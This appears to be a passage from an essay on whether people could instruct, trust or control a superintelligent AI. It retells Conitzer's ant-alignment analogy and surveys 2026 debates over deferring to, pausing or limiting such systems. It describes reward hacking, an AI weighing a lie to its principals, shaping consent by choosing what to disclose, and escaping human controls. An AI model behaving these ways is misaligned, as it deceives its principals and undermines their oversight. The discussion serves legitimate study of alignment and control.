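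The neuron studies weaken the case for this but don't refute it, because finding out when a neuron fires is different from finding out what, if anything, the model means. If a model's internal states correlate with the things we use the words for, and changing those states has the effects we would expect, the simplest interpretation is that the words have roughly their usual meanings. Eklund also notes that AI systems may not mean anything, and that people may only find it convenient to treat them as if they did.

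Cappelen and Dever mainly aim to show that alien contents are possible. They argue against Davidson that we might recognise a system's activity as intelligent because it sorts objects consistently, yet find that none of our categories match its groupings. Davidson's method of interpretation also relies on a speaker having beliefs and desires, which an AI system may lack.

They are more optimistic about communication than this suggests. People might find a content of their own that serves a similar purpose. "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so the two differ in meaning, but a listener who treats them as the same will usually understand the speaker well enough. Or people might adopt the system's category by introducing a new word for whatever the system is picking out, as Richardson suggests doing with the angels' "flurg". They could then study examples until they could apply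 the word themselves, much as grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's concepts from chess positions.

If people learned an AI system's category from examples, they would no longer lack it. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the category might require a concept that human minds can't form, or it might be something like grue with ten thousand exceptions. Nobody could learn that kind of category from examples, though anyone could look it up in a long enough list.

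## Could people instruct or trust a mind as far above them as they are above ants?

People who build a powerful AI system will have to tell it what they want in concepts they already have. If it has options that fit none of those concepts, their instructions may give it little guidance, however willing it is to obey. Nobody can give a real example of such an option, just as nobody can give one of an unthinkable truth. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer therefore uses an analogy in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2025). He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and asks which instructions would have turned out well for the ants.

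AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to act as people want. In the analogy, humans are aligned with ants if they do what ants would want, in terms of the ants' own concepts. Looking after ants as humans think best doesn't count. Conitzer assumes that any arrangement the ants choose is technically possible, so that he can ask whether it would be worth having.

### Seven ways to serve an ant

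Conitzer tells the story through seven short memoirs by humans who serve ants. In the first, they build bridges for their colony and spear any anteater that comes near, with little thought for their own safety. Then ants start dying in large numbers. The humans don't know what to do, or whether they should do anything, so they carry on with their work while colonies collapse. They have done every task well, but the ants have no concept of infectious disease, so the tasks never included studying it.

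In the second memoir, humans can act as they like, and killing anteaters gives them deep satisfaction, so they breed anteaters on vast farms, release them next to the colonies and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats a lot of ants first, which saddens the humans. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a system finds an unintended way to get a high score. In the usual example, a machine told to make paperclips turns everything it can into paperclips, an outcome people could have foreseen. The ants couldn't have foreseen the anteater farms, and nobody can explain the farms to them afterwards. Conitzer suggests that we might likewise never understand what had happened to us.

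The next three memoirs restrict what the humans may do. In the third, they can study the world in their spare time but still perform only the old tasks. They identify the fungus that is killing the ants but do nothing about it. As the ants die, the humans have fewer bridges to build and more time for research. People might produce an AI system like this by training it to copy approved actions, or by forbidding it to act on theories they can't understand.

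In the fourth, humans may only give the ants information. They can say where food and predators are, but they can't explain the fungus. Conitzer compares this to AI that only answers questions, such as the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed. The humans might have saved some ants by reporting a predator wherever there was an infected ant, but that would have been a lie. A superior mind might similarly have to decide whether to lie to save us when we couldn't use the truth.

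In the fifth case, humans may act on their own theories as long as the ants would recognise the action. They lead infected ants away from the colony and keep others from following. But the rule forbids using an antifungal drug, which is too far beyond anything ants understand, so many colonies collapse. The rule might not even prevent abuse. Humans could lead healthy ants towards an anteater, then spear it at the last moment for their own satisfaction.

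In the sixth memoir, humans treat a few of the ants' concepts as sacred. They may do anything except alter the ant hill or other central features of ant life. They fill Mars with laboratories, guard against meteorites and new diseases, and plan to steer the Earth to safety as the Sun ages. The ants, who don't know what a planet is, stay on Earth. Conitzer points out that they might have liked to spread to other planets, even if that meant slightly different hills, but the rule protecting their way of life prevents this. A sacred concept may also refer to something that doesn't exist. If people cared about what happened to ghosts, for example, an AI system that knew there were no ghosts would be in a difficult position.

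In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It has decided they would probably like to travel near the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop faster. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, about seven years would pass at home for each year on board. The council's members disagreed about this and have now moved on to quantum physics.

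Conitzer doubts that there is always a fact about what the ants would want if they understood the options, because ants that could understand them would no longer be much like ants. The same difficulty applies to Bostrom's suggestion that some things may be valuable for us even though we have no idea of them. If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own idea of what is good for ants.

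None of these arrangements is completely satisfactory, though Conitzer allows that he may have missed a better one. Complete satisfaction is a high standard, and only the anteater farms leave the ants clearly worse off than they would be without human help. The fungus would presumably have killed them anyway, and the humans on Mars protect them far better than anyone protects real ants. Conitzer accepts that people might settle for something like this, provided they acknowledge what they are giving up. The memoirs therefore illustrate missed benefits more than harm, partly because Conitzer assumes that the stronger party will cooperate.

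### Will AI be that far above us?

Conitzer admits that ants could never have brought humans under their control, and that humans and ants both evolved, whereas people build AI. He thinks these differences don't matter to his question, which is what success would look like, not how to achieve it. He also assumes that people keep roughly the brains they have now, without merging with machines.

His conclusions apply only to AI that is roughly as far above us as we are above ants. Many alignment researchers may have less advanced AI in mind, and he considers why they might be right.

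Intelligence may have a maximum not far above the human level. AI might understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then still usefully weigh in on its decisions, with a lot of effort. Conitzer finds it implausible that humans, who appeared so recently, are already close to a maximum. He takes more seriously the idea that language and culture let people keep learning, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that nothing important lies beyond human understanding. As evidence that something might, he mentions that people still have little intuitive feel for quantum physics after a century. But a lack of intuitive grasp, as with the tesseract, is weak evidence of a limit.

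AI might also be vastly better than us at only some things, which Conitzer finds more realistic. Such a system might design and release an organism that killed everyone, even if it couldn't develop new scientific theories or keep itself running for a year. Or AI might imitate people very well without much understanding, and still be dangerous because of its speed and scale. The mathematical proofs AI produced in 2026 show that the best current systems do more than shallow imitation, at least in mathematics, but their abilities are uneven, much like those of the system Conitzer describes.

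People might also ask for help with alignment from an AI system that isn't superintelligent but could build one that is. That system would probably know as little as we do about how things look to a superintelligence.

An AI system might be far above us intellectually but not know what it is like to be human, just as a brilliant colour scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room doesn't know what it is like to see red. People could then tell the system something it couldn't find out for itself.

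### What people can do that ants can't

People sometimes say that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with us because we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, takes the idea to be that ants have nothing we want, and that we could just take it if they did. She thinks this is broadly wrong. It also leaves out another obstacle to trade, that nobody can make an agreement with an ant.

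People can state their wishes in very general terms. Suppose a superior mind had offered to help a villager during the Black Death in 1348. The villager had no concept of a bacterium, and scientists didn't identify the one that causes plague until 1894. But he could have said, "Find out why we are dying and stop it." That instruction covers antibiotics, although he couldn't have imagined them. No ant could give an order like this, so Conitzer's humans went on building bridges while the colonies collapsed.

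The villager could also have checked the result by asking the mind to treat one village first, then counting the burials there and in a neighboring untreated village. He would have verified the treatment without understanding it, as with the computer-checked proofs. He would have learned whether it worked, but not whether it had a side effect that appeared a century later or that he had no concept of.

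People can also ask questions and refuse. If anteaters started multiplying around our homes, we would notice, ask why and demand that it stop. We could require the mind to get our consent before doing anything irreversible.

Consent is less useful when nobody can explain what people are consenting to. Suppose the mind offers us a new way of living that fits none of our concepts. It could truthfully tell us that we would never be ill or lonely again, and also that our children wouldn't recognise us. We might accept if we heard only the first and refuse if we heard only the second. If no description we can understand conveys the whole change, the mind largely determines our answer by choosing what to tell us.

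A superior mind would therefore still face the council's problem, despite the differences between people and ants. Talking to us would give it much better evidence than the council gets from observing ants, but our wishes may still not determine what it should do about options we can't understand. Conitzer's other main conclusion, that we would lose much of a mind's help by limiting it to what we understand, holds in a weaker form. We can ask for a result without understanding the method, so restricting the mind to methods we understand would lose more of its help than necessary. His suggestion that we might never know what had hit us applies only to harms that leave no trace we would notice or think to look for.

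Ants also had no say in how clever humans became, whereas people can decide whether to build a superior mind and could stop at one whose plans they can still judge. Conitzer can ignore this choice when he asks what success would look like, but it matters a great deal for policy.

### Defer, refuse or restrict

Because human understanding is limited, some people think we should defer to a wiser mind, and others think we should never build one. A third group wants to build one but limit it to actions that people can assess.

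Conitzer describes, without endorsing, the best argument for deferring to a superior mind. If moral realism is true, there are facts about right and wrong, and such a mind is more likely than we are to discover them. We might then feel more comfortable leaving decisions to it. But it would also have to want to act on what it discovered, and we might hate the result. Conitzer asks whether we would accept the right thing if it turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with lizards.

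The main objection is that we have less reason to trust a mind we can't understand. Patients trust doctors whose reasoning they can't follow, but other doctors can follow it, and anyone can see whether the patients recover. If no human could follow a mind's reasoning or judge its results, we couldn't tell whether it was wise or foolish. Deferring to such a mind may also be hard to reverse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI replaces human labour and thinking bit by bit, it can weaken the ways people control society, such as voting and consumer choice.

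Some people argue against building such a mind at all, or at least against racing to build one. Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote in a post described in Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026) that it is hard, almost by definition, to predict what something smarter than you will do. He concluded that it would be madness for countries to race to build such systems, and called for international coordination. Mowshowitz argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that if people do build superintelligence, the alternatives to letting AI take charge are either worse or too unstable to last.

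In TIME's *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face finds it odd that some leaders expect AI to solve the world's problems in ways nobody has thought of, yet never to escape the controls people devise. Her objection is a good reason to doubt that people can foresee every way of escaping, though a mind that could escape might not want to.

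In October 2025, a group of scientists, policymakers and actors called for a halt to superintelligence until someone proves it safe and controllable, according to Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025). If such a mind were incomprehensible, people might never find that proof, and the halt would be permanent. They would then give up whatever cures and discoveries it could have provided.

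AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* adds that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, as electricity was. The strength of this argument depends on how capable AI becomes. The mathematical results of 2026 make very capable AI more plausible, but they don't test the essay's prediction that AI will take decades to transform society.

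OpenAI favours a version of the third policy. In *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman gave the reason in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), "AI systems vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." The limits could rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable. This policy is attractive because people would get much of the benefit of a superior mind and could still notice and correct its mistakes.

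Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if developers must show they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, as OpenAI proposes. But OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which doesn't show whether anyone can judge what the model does. OpenAI also suggests basing the first threshold on how well people can monitor a model, which is more relevant.

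A more serious objection is that people may not keep to such limits. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay giving his own views, Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate money better than people can. If human involvement only slows the company down, its owners have a powerful incentive to stop checking. Limits are even harder to keep in cases like Conitzer's antifungal drug, because the more good a forbidden action would do, the harder it is to keep forbidding it.

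### A dispute among AI companies

People argued publicly about these policies in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers. This is a good argument for cars because anyone can count accidents, but it doesn't support deferring to a mind whose results nobody can judge.

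Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. Amodei has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions than AI would. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*. Elon Musk repeated his long-standing view that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors".

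Ball told Mills that expecting a handover is extremely common in AI safety circles, though not everyone who expects one welcomes it. He rejects this view himself, but in a lecture covered in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he admitted he could be wrong, particularly if companies run by AI start to outcompete those run by people.

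An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have always claimed it leads to better decisions, and that even if this were true, people shouldn't give up self-determination for efficiency. He thinks the same argument applies to government by AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) says Axios stood by its report. Mowshowitz considered the report uncharitable at best and found Amodei's reply consistent with his other public statements.

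On Amodei's view, even a perfectly wise mind that explained itself clearly would have no right to govern, so his argument doesn't depend on whether people can understand the AI. That makes his argument a stronger objection to deference than doubts about the mind's competence, which a good enough track record might remove.

He distinguishes government by AI from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The drug is an easy case because people can test it. Other tasks are harder to separate from government. In a 2024 essay, Amodei suggested that AI systems might one day distribute resources based on what they judged worth rewarding in humans, perhaps guided by human values. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that Altman rejected such a future in early November.

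People could also lose control without anyone deciding to hand it over. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science, because the systems that run the world will be far beyond us. This could happen even if every thought involved were one that humans could in principle understand. A financial system could consist entirely of contracts that a patient lawyer could read and still change too quickly for all the world's lawyers to keep up.
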